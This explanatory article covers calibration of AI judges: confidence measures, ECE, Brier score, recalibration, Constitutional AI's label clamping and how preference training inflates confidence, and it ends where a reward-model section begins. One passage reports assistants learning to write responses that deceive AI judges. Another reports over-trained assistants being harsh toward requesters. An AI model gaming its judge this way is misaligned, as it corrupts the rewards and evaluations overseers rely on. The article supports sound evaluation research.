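# Confidence pressure on AI judges and the loss of calibrated uncertainty

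## What a judge's confidence is and how it is tested

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's output or picks the better of two outputs. Developers use AI judges to score systems on benchmarks, to rank candidates before a release, and to supply the reward in training, which human raters used to do. Some judges are ordinary chat models prompted to give a verdict (the grade or the choice). Others have had further training as judges, and many write out their reasoning before giving the verdict.

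A judge's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own verdict being correct. Without it, a verdict gives no indication of how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose two judges are both right 90% of the time, but one gives low confidence to most of its errors while the other gives 99% to every verdict. A person can find most of the first judge's errors by checking its low-confidence verdicts, but the second judge's confidence doesn't help locate any. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make this argument about language models in general. They also reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no measure of how well any model's confidence matched its accuracy.

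Several common ways of building judges make the problem worse because they reward verdicts for being decisive, or for being the same on every run, whether or not they are right. Confidence pressure means any such feature of training, labels or prompting. A judge built under it may stay as accurate, or even become more accurate, while its doubtful verdicts start to look the same as its safe ones.

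### What people use the confidence for

The most obvious use is deciding which verdicts a person should check. Without usable confidence, as Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, point out, an organisation has to trust every verdict blindly or review them all by hand, which defeats the purpose of having a judge. With it, the organisation can accept verdicts above a threshold and send the rest to a person or to a slower, better judge. (Where to put the threshold, and what guarantee can come with it, is a statistical question in its own right.)

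Confidence can also weight training rewards. When a judge's verdicts are used to train another model, a wrong verdict moves that model in the wrong direction, so it makes sense to give doubtful verdicts less weight. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, where a single model writes questions, checks them, answers them and judges the answers. Their method multiplies each training update on an answer by the question's quality score, the confidence in that score, and the judge's confidence in its verdict, with a floor of 0.1. If the judge's confidence is the same on every answer, it can't help separate doubtful verdicts from reliable ones. Other systems use the judge's probability as the reward. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), earlier work of this kind never measured whether those probabilities stayed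 accurate on the outputs of the model in training.

In debate, two experts argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. A judge who gives a probability provides more information than one who only names a winner. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had human judges put a probability on each answer and scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability on that debater's side. Moving the judge from 60% to 90% raises a debater's score from −0.74 to −0.15 and lowers the opponent's from −1.32 to −3.32, so a debater gains even from partly persuading the judge. If the judge jumped to 99% after every debate, the scores would always be −0.01 and −6.64, however close the argument had been. AI models now serve as judges too. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*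 (2024) describes training a calibrated judge model as part of training the debaters, and in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) the rewards come from a frozen language model weaker than the debaters.

The format of the argument also affects a judge's confidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true and how confident they were, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. In half of the 896 sessions, two copies of the model debated the claim. In the other half, a single consultant argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. The study scored judges with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Judges started slightly worse than that in both formats.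 Debate improved their score from 0.272 to 0.231, while advice from the consultant worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Even after debate, judges were overconfident when they claimed more than 80% confidence.

The experimenters chose the 51 debate judges from the 68 people who had already done the consultancy sessions, partly for thoughtful engagement. Some of the gap may therefore come from better or more practised judges, though the two starting scores were close. The result is also about people. The scoring method carries over to AI judges, and perhaps so does a suspicion of one-sided argument, since the consultant barely changed the judges' accuracy (61.4% before, 60.0% after) but made their stated confidence much worse.

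### Four ways to read it

A language model has no single confidence readout, and researchers use at least four.

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the verdict is "A" or "B", one can measure the judge's confidence by comparing the probabilities of those two tokens. However, many commercial systems don't provide these token probabilities.

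One way to get a judge's confidence is to prompt it to state a number, such as "80%". This works with any model, but the number changes with the wording of the prompt.

Agreement across repeated runs is measured by sampling the same judgment, say, ten times with some randomness and counting the votes. Eight votes out of ten for A give a confidence of 80%, but this takes ten times the compute of a single run.

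Hidden states are the model's internal activations while it produces the verdict. A researcher collects verdicts already known to be right or wrong and trains a small linear model, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether each verdict is right. This requires access to the model's internals as well as the labelled verdicts.

Stated confidence and agreement across runs can give different results for the same judge. Radharapu and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on comparisons where the right answer was the one human raters preferred. For a judge built on Llama 70B, the gap was 0.12 with stated confidence and 0.23 with agreement across runs. For one built on Qwen 32B, the gaps were 0.19 and 0.08, respectively. So a claim that a judge is overconfident means little without knowing how its confidence was measured.

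### Entropy, and two kinds of doubt

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability. With two options, a 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, 80/20 has 0.72 and 99/1 has 0.08. Low entropy therefore means high confidence, and some methods calculate confidence from entropy. Wei and colleagues define confidence at each token as 1 minus the entropy divided by its largest possible value, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and then average over the judge's whole output. Because this divisor is so large, a judge with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens that is split exactly 50/50 between two verdict tokens would still get a confidence of 0.94 at that token.

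A judge's predicted distribution can be spread out for two reasons. There may be a clear answer that the judge lacks the knowledge to find, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Or people may really disagree, which is called aleatoric uncertainty, and a 50/50 prediction may accurately describe how they would vote. Asking an expert for another label reduces the first kind of uncertainty but not the second. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) models both and shows that the entropy of the predicted distribution is exactly their sum, so ranking cases by entropy does not distinguish between them.

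Lail tried to separate them on a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. The task was to choose the 10% of cases where extra human labels would most reduce the error in the estimated split of opinion. Choosing by estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing by entropy. But the much simpler rule of picking the cases with the fewest labels so far did about as well as estimated ignorance, removing 14.3 units.

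In the same work, Lail asked GPT-5.6-terra to predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from descriptions of varying detail. With no information about a die, the model's average stated confidence was 91 out of 100. When the model was told only that the die was weighted, its average confidence fell to 0.4, but its error was nearly the same in both conditions (0.53 and 0.54, on a scale from 0 to 2).

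### Calibration and discrimination

A judge is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a batch of verdicts, and it is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30% of answers that are wrong.

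The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right verdicts, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

The result depends somewhat on where the bin edges fall. A worse problem, which *CALIBER* (2026) also raises, is that a model can get an ECE near zero by reporting its average accuracy on every case, as in the always-0.7 example. Something close to this happens with real judges. Radharapu and colleagues found that the Llama 70B judge's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.145 on JudgeBench, a hard set of comparisons, but only 0.045 on the easier RewardBench. They attribute the lower figure to the judge's high accuracy on the easy set, which made its habitually high confidence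 look well calibrated.

The Brier score is harder to manipulate. It is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the confidence in a verdict and $y$ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. A wrong verdict scores 0.36 at 60% confidence and 0.98 at 99%. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true belief, which makes it usable as a training reward.

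Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones, regardless of the exact confidence values. Its standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

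The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and a little algebra, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out, separates them. Take a bin where the confidence is $p$ and the share of right verdicts is $q$. The average squared error there is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which rearranges to $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Averaging over bins, and writing $\bar{y}$ for overall accuracy and $w_k$ for the share of verdicts in bin $k$, gives

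$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the sum of $w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$ over the bins. It measures calibration error, so smaller is better. Resolution is the sum of $w_k(q_k-\bar{y})^2$ over the bins. It is large when accuracy differs a lot between bins, meaning that the judge's confidence separates verdicts that are likely correct from doubtful ones. The uncertainty term, $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, depends only on overall accuracy.

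Accuracy alone is a poor guide to calibration. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option questions and asked how confident they were in each answer. Five of the models had worse Brier scores than random guessing with a flat 25% confidence. These models were answering questions, not judging, but Radharapu and colleagues saw something similar in judges. Versions with and without special training differed in accuracy but had about the same calibration.

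### One judge, four sets of numbers

A hypothetical judge makes 10,000 comparisons and gets 8,000 right. In 6,000 of them the better answer is fairly clear, and the judge is right 95% of the time. The other 4,000 are hard, and it is right 57.5% of the time, not much better than a coin flip. In what follows, its verdicts stay the same and only its confidence changes.

| Version | Confidence on the 6,000 | Confidence on the 4,000 | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
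|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.95 | 0.575 | 0.126 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Inflated, order kept | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.169 | 0.154 | 0.78 |
| Saturated | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.196 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Saturated, then recalibrated | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.50 |

Saturation means that nearly all of a judge's verdicts have the same extreme confidence, so confidence can no longer be used to rank them. Recalibration means adjusting the confidence after training, using a function fitted on labelled examples.

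Suppose the budget covers human checks of 4,000 verdicts. If people check the 4,000 that the calibrated judge puts at 0.575, they find 1,700 of the 2,000 errors. The 4,000 that the inflated judge puts at 0.90 contain the same 1,700. The saturated judge gives them no reason to prefer one verdict to another, so they check at random and can expect to find 800 errors. Recalibrating that judge to 0.80 doesn't change the expected number.

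Yet the inflated judge scores worse than the recalibrated saturated judge on both the Brier score (0.169 against 0.160) and ECE (0.154 against 0). Anyone choosing by those two measures would pick the saturated judge, which is useless for finding errors. In the Brier decomposition, the inflated judge's reliability error of 0.043 outweighs its resolution of 0.034, but that error can be removed.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compares ways of deciding when a system may act on a model's output without review. A constant prediction scores 0.16 in this comparison. The method that ranked outputs best had the highest resolution, 0.064, but its reliability error was about 0.07. The two nearly cancel, so the method scores about the same as the constant prediction.

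### What recalibration can repair

Platt scaling can remove the inflated judge's reliability error. It converts the confidence to log-odds, multiplies by a slope, adds an intercept and converts back. A slope of 1.10 and an intercept of −2.12 turn 0.99 into 0.95 and 0.90 into 0.575, and the Brier score drops to 0.126. Temperature scaling, which only divides the log-odds by a constant, could not remove the error entirely here because the hard cases need their confidence lowered far more than the easy ones.

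No function can do the same for the saturated judge, because all 10,000 verdicts have a confidence of 0.99 and any function must map them to the same value. The best single value is 0.80. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves more generally that recalibration can reduce the reliability error but cannot recover information lost in the score. Recalibration can therefore repair inflation but not saturation, although it may still be possible to recover the ranking from a different reading of the same judge, such as its hidden states. An ECE of zero, before or after recalibration, does not show that the confidence is useful.

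Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) report in *VERDI* that a judge's token probabilities saturate above 0.999 when it has to give its verdict in a structured format. A recalibrating function could spread these probabilities out again if the small differences between them still ranked right verdicts above wrong ones. AUROC measures how well they do this, with 0.5 being chance. For three Qwen judges it was between 0.32 and 0.49, meaning that wrong verdicts tended to get higher confidence than right ones.

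Correcting even simple overconfidence requires labels from the right task. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitted recalibration functions for eight small judges on one kind of task and applied them to another, in 448 combinations. Platt scaling transferred this way made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new task made it worse in 9%. Each test set had only 24 items, so only the averages mean much, but they favour fitting a correction on a few labels from the new task over reusing one from another task.

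### Where the pressure comes from

Training improves what developers measure, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that calibration decays largely because developers do not measure it. For judges the pressure takes five main forms:

- Written reasoning: a judge that argues its way to a verdict computes the final probability with its own argument already on the page, and that probability can sit near 1 even when the argument is bad.
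- Preference training: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward learned from human preferences, can damage calibration even as accuracy improves.
- Entropy rewards: these pay a model for concentrating its output distribution, without any correct answers to check it against.
- Correctness and consistency rewards: these pay a judge for the right verdict, or for the same verdict when the two answers swap places, and pay nothing for accurate confidence.
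- Forced-choice labels: these record a single winner even where human raters split 55 to 45, so the training target for that comparison is 100%.

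## Constitutional AI: written reasoning that made the judge too certain

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into the problem with written reasoning while trying to train a chat assistant to be harmless without paying people to label harmful responses. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model do the labelling, guided by a short list of written principles called the "constitution".

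### How the judge's doubt reached the reward

The judge was a pretrained language model, trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Its prompt contained a conversation, two responses marked (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random from a set of 16. One of these principles asked which response was less harmful and told the judge to pick what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. The prompt ended with "The answer is:", and the researchers took the judge's probabilities for A and B as the continuation and rescaled them to add up to 1.

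These probabilities became the training labels. If the judge gave A 70%, the pair got a soft label of 0.70. A hard label would have recorded only that A won. Anthropic produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way, added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and trained a preference model on the mixture. The preference model scores one response at a time, and its score served as the reward in the assistant's reinforcement learning. So when the judge only slightly preferred one response, the difference in reward was small.

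Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspected this was because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated, and on their test comparisons the judge's probabilities did match its accuracy reasonably well.

### Reading a probability after the argument

Constitutional AI also had the judge reason step by step before answering, which clearly improved the accuracy of the larger models on 438 test comparisons. To produce labels with reasoning, the paper switched to an assistant already trained with RLHF, because that assistant wrote better arguments. But the arguments usually ended by naming one response as better, so the probabilities then assigned to A and B were close to 0 or 1 and badly calibrated.

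A little probability explains why. Write $x$ for the prompt and $r$ for the reasoning the judge happens to write. The overall chance that the judge picks A is

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(A \mid x, r)$$

Suppose that in a close case, 70% of the arguments the judge might write favour A and 30% favour B, and that the judge follows its own argument 99% of the time. Across all runs, its probability of choosing A is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. But in a single run, once the argument is written, that probability is either 0.99 or 0.01, because the uncertainty was about which argument the judge would write.

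Averaging over several runs restores some of the uncertainty. When Bai and colleagues tested accuracy, averaging the probabilities from five runs gave a further small improvement. They did not do this for the training labels, where it would have multiplied the amount of reasoning to generate. Five runs also give only a coarse estimate, since all five would agree 17% of the time in the 70/30 example.

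The 2022 work can't show that reasoning alone caused the extreme probabilities, because the judge also changed and RLHF can inflate confidence by itself. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) later tested judges that check claims against evidence and return one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. One of them, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, wrote its reasoning before its verdict. Across 279 responses, the lowest probability it gave its chosen verdict was 0.99998. In 57 of these responses, it chose "supported" or "refuted" although the dataset's label was "conflicting", and "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely tokens.

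Xu then compared these verdicts with the same model's verdicts on a different serving setup, using the same prompts and no random sampling. The two sets disagreed on 62 of the 279 cases (22%). If the 99.998% confidence had been well calibrated, changing the serving setup should not have altered so many verdicts.

High confidence after reasoning can be justified. *CALIBER*, which is about models answering questions, distinguishes the chance that a model will solve a problem from the chance that the answer it has just reasoned its way to is correct. The same distinction applies to judges. A judge that has found an arithmetic mistake in one response has good reason to be surer than it was at the start. But the judge's probability is often just as high after a bad argument. The saturated probabilities that Qi and colleagues measured also came after a written analysis. With GPT-4.1-mini as the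 judge, their AUROCs on three public fact-checking and summary-checking sets ran from 0.37 to 0.52, about chance or worse. Some of the company's own simpler checks were exceptions, such as grammar, where the AUROC was 0.995.

The written analysis was more informative. Qi and colleagues fitted a small model to features of the text, such as the share of reasoning steps that agreed with the final verdict, and got AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.91 on the same three sets.

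### Clamping to 40–60%

Anthropic's fix was to clamp the labels. Any probability above 0.60 became 0.60, and any below 0.40 became 0.40.

To see what this does, take a preference model that gives response A a score higher than B's by $d$. The standard training method turns that gap into a probability that A is better, $1/(1+e^{-d})$, and penalises the model for any mismatch with the label $t$. The penalty is smallest when

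$$d = \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A label of 0.99 requires a reward gap of ln(0.99/0.01), about 4.6, while a label of 0.60 requires ln(0.60/0.40), about 0.41. A hard label of 1 requires an infinite gap, so training keeps widening it until something else stops it.

| Judge's probability for A | Gap with no clamp | Gap with a 20–80% clamp | Gap with a 40–60% clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
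| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Bai and colleagues found that the 20–80% clamp improved results slightly and the 40–60% clamp improved them further, so they used the tighter one for their main results. Without clamping, they write, the trained assistants learned to give "more extreme responses". They don't define "extreme" or give numbers for it, and they describe their comparison of label types as qualitative. They do report that over-trained assistants from the same project were too harsh with people who made harmful requests, or tended to add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

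The effect of overconfident labels probably depends partly on whether the judge's mistakes are scattered or systematic. Suppose that, across many similar comparisons, the judge is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice 0.99. If the mistakes are scattered, the labels average 0.794, which corresponds to a gap of 1.35. A calibrated label of 0.80 would give a gap of 1.39, so the overconfidence does little damage. But if the judge always favours, say, the more preachy response, the errors don't cancel out, and the preference model learns a gap of 4.6 in favour of preachiness. Clamping reduces that gap to 0.41, but it also reduces the gap in the scattered case from 1.35 to 0.24, which is much too small.

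The clamp limits the harm from a confident mistake, but it doesn't restore calibration. After clamping, 0.65 and 0.99 become the same label, which erases any real difference between a slight preference and near certainty. The labels can even end up further from the truth. Suppose the judge is right on 85% of comparisons and gives every verdict 0.99. Its confidence is 14 points too high and its Brier score is 0.147. Clamping to 0.60 makes its confidence 25 points too low and raises its Brier score to 0.190. The clamped labels are worse by both measures, although they may well be safer to train on.

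The clamp lost little information when applied to the judge that reasoned, because nearly all of that judge's probabilities were already at 0 or 1. Applied to the judge that didn't reason, it would have thrown away most of what made soft labels better than hard ones. Reasoning also had only a modest benefit in the finished assistants, which were slightly more harmless but slightly less helpful than those trained without it.

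### The average or the top verdict

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied the same loss of information in judges used for evaluation in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They tested GPT-4o and three smaller models, each with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. The judges either scored responses from 1 to 9 (one at a time or two together) or picked the better of two.

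The study compared two ways of turning a judge's probabilities into a score: taking the most probable score, or averaging all the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. If a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6, the most probable score is 7 for both, so they tie. The averages are 7.4 and 6.6, so the first response wins under the second method.

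The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, though these cases are far from independent because they reuse the same four models and two benchmarks. Ties explain much of the average's advantage. When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time without reasoning, the top-score method tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the average was 72% accurate on those pairs.

Writing out reasoning first removes most of the advantage of averaging over a judge's score distribution, because it narrows that distribution. In a test that held the model fixed, unlike the 2022 comparison, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on that task fell from 0.103 of the scale without reasoning to 0.039 with it. When researchers used the average score, judging without written reasoning won 30 of 40 comparisons. The difference was large for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored responses one at a time and reached 79.3%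 accuracy on RewardBench without reasoning and 72.7% with it. When researchers used only the most likely score, the gap was much smaller (72.2% against 69.6%).

The results were different when the judge had to name the better of two responses, the format Constitutional AI used. Reasoning generally helped the smaller models, sometimes by a lot. Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained specifically for judging, dropped from 75.4% to 33.4% on one benchmark without its reasoning. Reasoning also improved Llama's squared error on RewardBench, from 0.214 to 0.187, but GPT-4o's squared error in this format was always lower without it. A weak judge seems to need the reasoning to get the comparison right at all, and this benefit can outweigh the loss of information about how close the comparison was.

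### The case for letting judges reason

Other evidence favours reasoning more strongly. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen 3 models with their "thinking" mode on and off. Thinking raised accuracy on RewardBench by about 10 points and used less than twice as much compute. The paper also tested whether the 4B model kept its verdict after irrelevant changes, such as swapping the order of the responses or adding a note that 90% of people preferred one of them. The model kept its verdict about 91% of the time with thinking and 85% without.

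This conflicts less with Wang and colleagues' findings than it appears to. Jayarao and colleagues counted final verdicts, not probabilities, so their study doesn't show whether the thinking judges were less confident when they were wrong. Their non-thinking judges also had to give a written verdict, the method that discards the most information. Where the two studies overlap, with small models choosing between two responses, both find that reasoning helps.

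How much reasoning helps also depends on the subject. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the thinking and non-thinking modes of Qwen 3 models on three benchmarks and found the largest gains in maths and coding, where a judge can check the steps. On safety and factual knowledge, the gains were small and accuracy sometimes fell. Jayarao and colleagues' 4B judge showed the same pattern. Thinking raised its score from 77% to 96% on reasoning tasks but only from 84% to 88% on safety, where it reached 95% with a detailed rubric and no thinking. Constitutional AI's judge compared responses for harmlessness, so it probably gave up its calibrated labels in an area where reasoning helps relatively little.

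Written reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model worse at judging where people disagree; the effect also depends on the type of reasoning. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to predict how human raters would split. Reasoning learned through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made the predictions worse, while ordinary step-by-step prompting improved those of RLHF-trained models.

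Reasoning judges now supply training rewards as well. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and used them to train assistants. The reward was the judge's average score on a scale from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability of each score, with no clamp. The larger judge scored assistants trained with reasoning judges far higher than those trained with non-reasoning ones, partly because the former had learned to write responses that deceive AI judges. The study did not measure calibration, so it does not show how much the judges' certainty contributed.

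Some newer judges give verdicts without writing any reasoning. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight "typed decision models", most of them language models retrained to return a probability for each option and no text. On 439 comparisons of ordinary chat responses, they were right 65% to 78% of the time, against 72% to 80% for five 2026 language models that explained themselves first. Their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.07 to 0.25, so leaving out the reasoning does not guarantee calibration. But for most kinds of irrelevant change, their less confident verdicts were more likely to flip. Such changes flipped 30% of the verdicts they gave with less than 60% confidence and 3% of those above 90%.

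The eight judges that didn't write explanations were also easier to sway. Swapping the order of the responses biased all eight, but none of the five 2026 judges that wrote explanations. Two of the eight, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are retrained versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which was one of the five. A note claiming that most people preferred the worse response changed 6% of Qwen's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26% and 27% for the two retrained judges. The retraining could have caused this difference as easily as the lack of explanations, and the study can't separate the two.

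## GPT-4 and other chat models: calibration before and after preference training

Most AI judges are built from chat models, so any effect of chat training on a model's confidence can carry over to the judge. Developers build a chat model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which predicts the next token of ordinary text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually through instruction tuning (imitating good answers to instructions) and then preference training such as RLHF.

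Most evidence on how post-training affects confidence comes from models answering questions. A judge choosing between A and B produces the same kind of token probabilities as a model choosing between exam answers, so overconfidence probably carries over to judging. The size of the effect may differ, and only tests on judges themselves, such as those with hidden-state probes, can show whether it does.

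### The two GPT-4 plots

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It sorted the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D on each question into bins, and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The expected calibration error was 0.007 for the base model, which is almost perfect, and 0.074 after post-training.

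A loss of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the change. OpenAI found that, on average, the base and RLHF versions did equally well on the multiple-choice parts of a set of human exams.

An ECE of 0.074 understates overconfidence because it counts all four answer options. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, always assigns 95% probability to its chosen answer, and splits the other 5% equally. Its confidence in its chosen answers is 15 points too high, and the probability it gives each of the other three options is 5 points too low. The average gap over all four is 7.5 points, or an ECE of 0.075. An ECE computed only on chosen answers would be 0.15.

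The plots cover only one model and one multiple-choice test. They compare the start and end of post-training, so they can't show which stage worsened calibration, and they come with no measure of discrimination. GPT-4 looked much better calibrated in another early test, which used practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to which GPT-4 gave about 96% probability were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with similar probabilities.

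### Repairing the damage with one temperature

A year earlier, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) had reported the same problem in Anthropic's models. The large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but an RLHF model trained from the same base looked badly miscalibrated. Dividing the RLHF model's log-probabilities by a single temperature, 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three tests.

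For a judge with two options, a temperature of 2.5 would turn 99.9% into 94%, 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%, without changing their order. If RLHF had destroyed the ranking, no temperature could have brought the calibration curves back close to the diagonal, so this result suggests that RLHF inflated the model's confidence.

There is a simple way to see how RLHF could produce damage of this kind. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write $\pi_0$ for the starting model's probabilities, $r$ for the reward and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The best possible trained model is then

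$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reward tends to be higher for answers to which the starting model already gave high probability, so that $r$ is roughly $c \ln \pi_0$ plus a constant, then $\pi$ is roughly proportional to $\pi_0^{\,1+c/\beta}$. This is a sharper version of the original distribution, and a temperature of $1+c/\beta$ undoes the sharpening. But if the reward favours answers for reasons unrelated to how likely they are to be right, the distortion has a different shape and a single temperature can't remove it.

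Kadavath and colleagues called their test a "quick experiment" and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling only partly corrected the calibration of a preference-trained Mistral-7B on questions unlike those used to set the temperature. The model's high-confidence answers were still right less often than its confidence implied.

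Even after successful recalibration, a model's confidence can be of little use. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) gives the example of Phi, a small model whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.60, not far above chance. A temperature of 3.4 lowered its ECE to 0.047 but made its wrong answers no easier to identify.

### Instruction tuning or RLHF?

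In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effects of the training stages using LLaMA-7B, a small open model. They measured calibration on predicting ordinary text, completing facts from Wikipedia and answering MMLU questions. Most of the loss of calibration came from instruction tuning, and RLHF afterwards did not worsen it significantly. This differs from the common summary of the GPT-4 plots as "RLHF ruins calibration".

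Calibration also depended on the instruction data. Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, harmed it more than OpenAssistant, a set written by volunteers, even with the same number of examples. On MMLU, the first pass through the OpenAssistant data improved calibration, but later passes made it worse. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to Alpaca because its examples are so alike.

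However, the study's RLHF was much milder than what a large developer would use. The rankings came from GPT-4 rather than people, and the training used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The study also found that LoRA protects calibration during instruction tuning, so RLHF may have looked harmless partly because of this setup.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with three versions of Mistral-7B. The base and instruction-tuned versions were both better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The paper's explanation is that, unlike DPO, pretraining and instruction tuning both use a proper scoring rule, the log-probability of the next token,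 which rewards a model for matching the real frequencies.

These results are compatible if both training stages can harm calibration and the amount of harm depends on the training recipe. A proper scoring rule only rewards matching the frequencies in the training data, and those frequencies are misleading when the dataset is small and repetitive. Neither study establishes what happened in GPT-4.

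The differences between recipes are large. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of six open models on MMLU. It also tested the chat versions without the chat template, the formatting that marks user and assistant messages. Post-training raised ECE by 0.131 on average, and the template added another 0.027. So most of the increase comes from the changed weights, and running a judge without the template doesn't avoid it.

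| Model | Accuracy (chat) | ECE (base) | ECE (chat) | Accuracy plus ECE (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 0.066 | 0.167 | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79% | 0.057 | 0.109 | 90% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73% | 0.043 | 0.242 | 97% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83% | 0.040 | 0.137 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58% | 0.062 | 0.421 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 0.103 | 0.245 | 99% |

The last column is a rough estimate of each chat model's average confidence, since confidence equals accuracy plus the gap when a model is overconfident throughout. The two Llama models' confidence scores look inflated but still vary somewhat, while the Gemma models' scores look saturated. Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 42% of the questions but gave nearly 100% confidence to almost every answer, so using it as a judge would probably require another way to measure its confidence. Tiny differences near 100% might still rank its answers, but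 these figures don't show whether they do.

### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, investigated whether overconfidence after preference training comes from the reward model, which scores responses during RLHF. A reward model is a kind of AI judge, so their findings are also evidence about judges.

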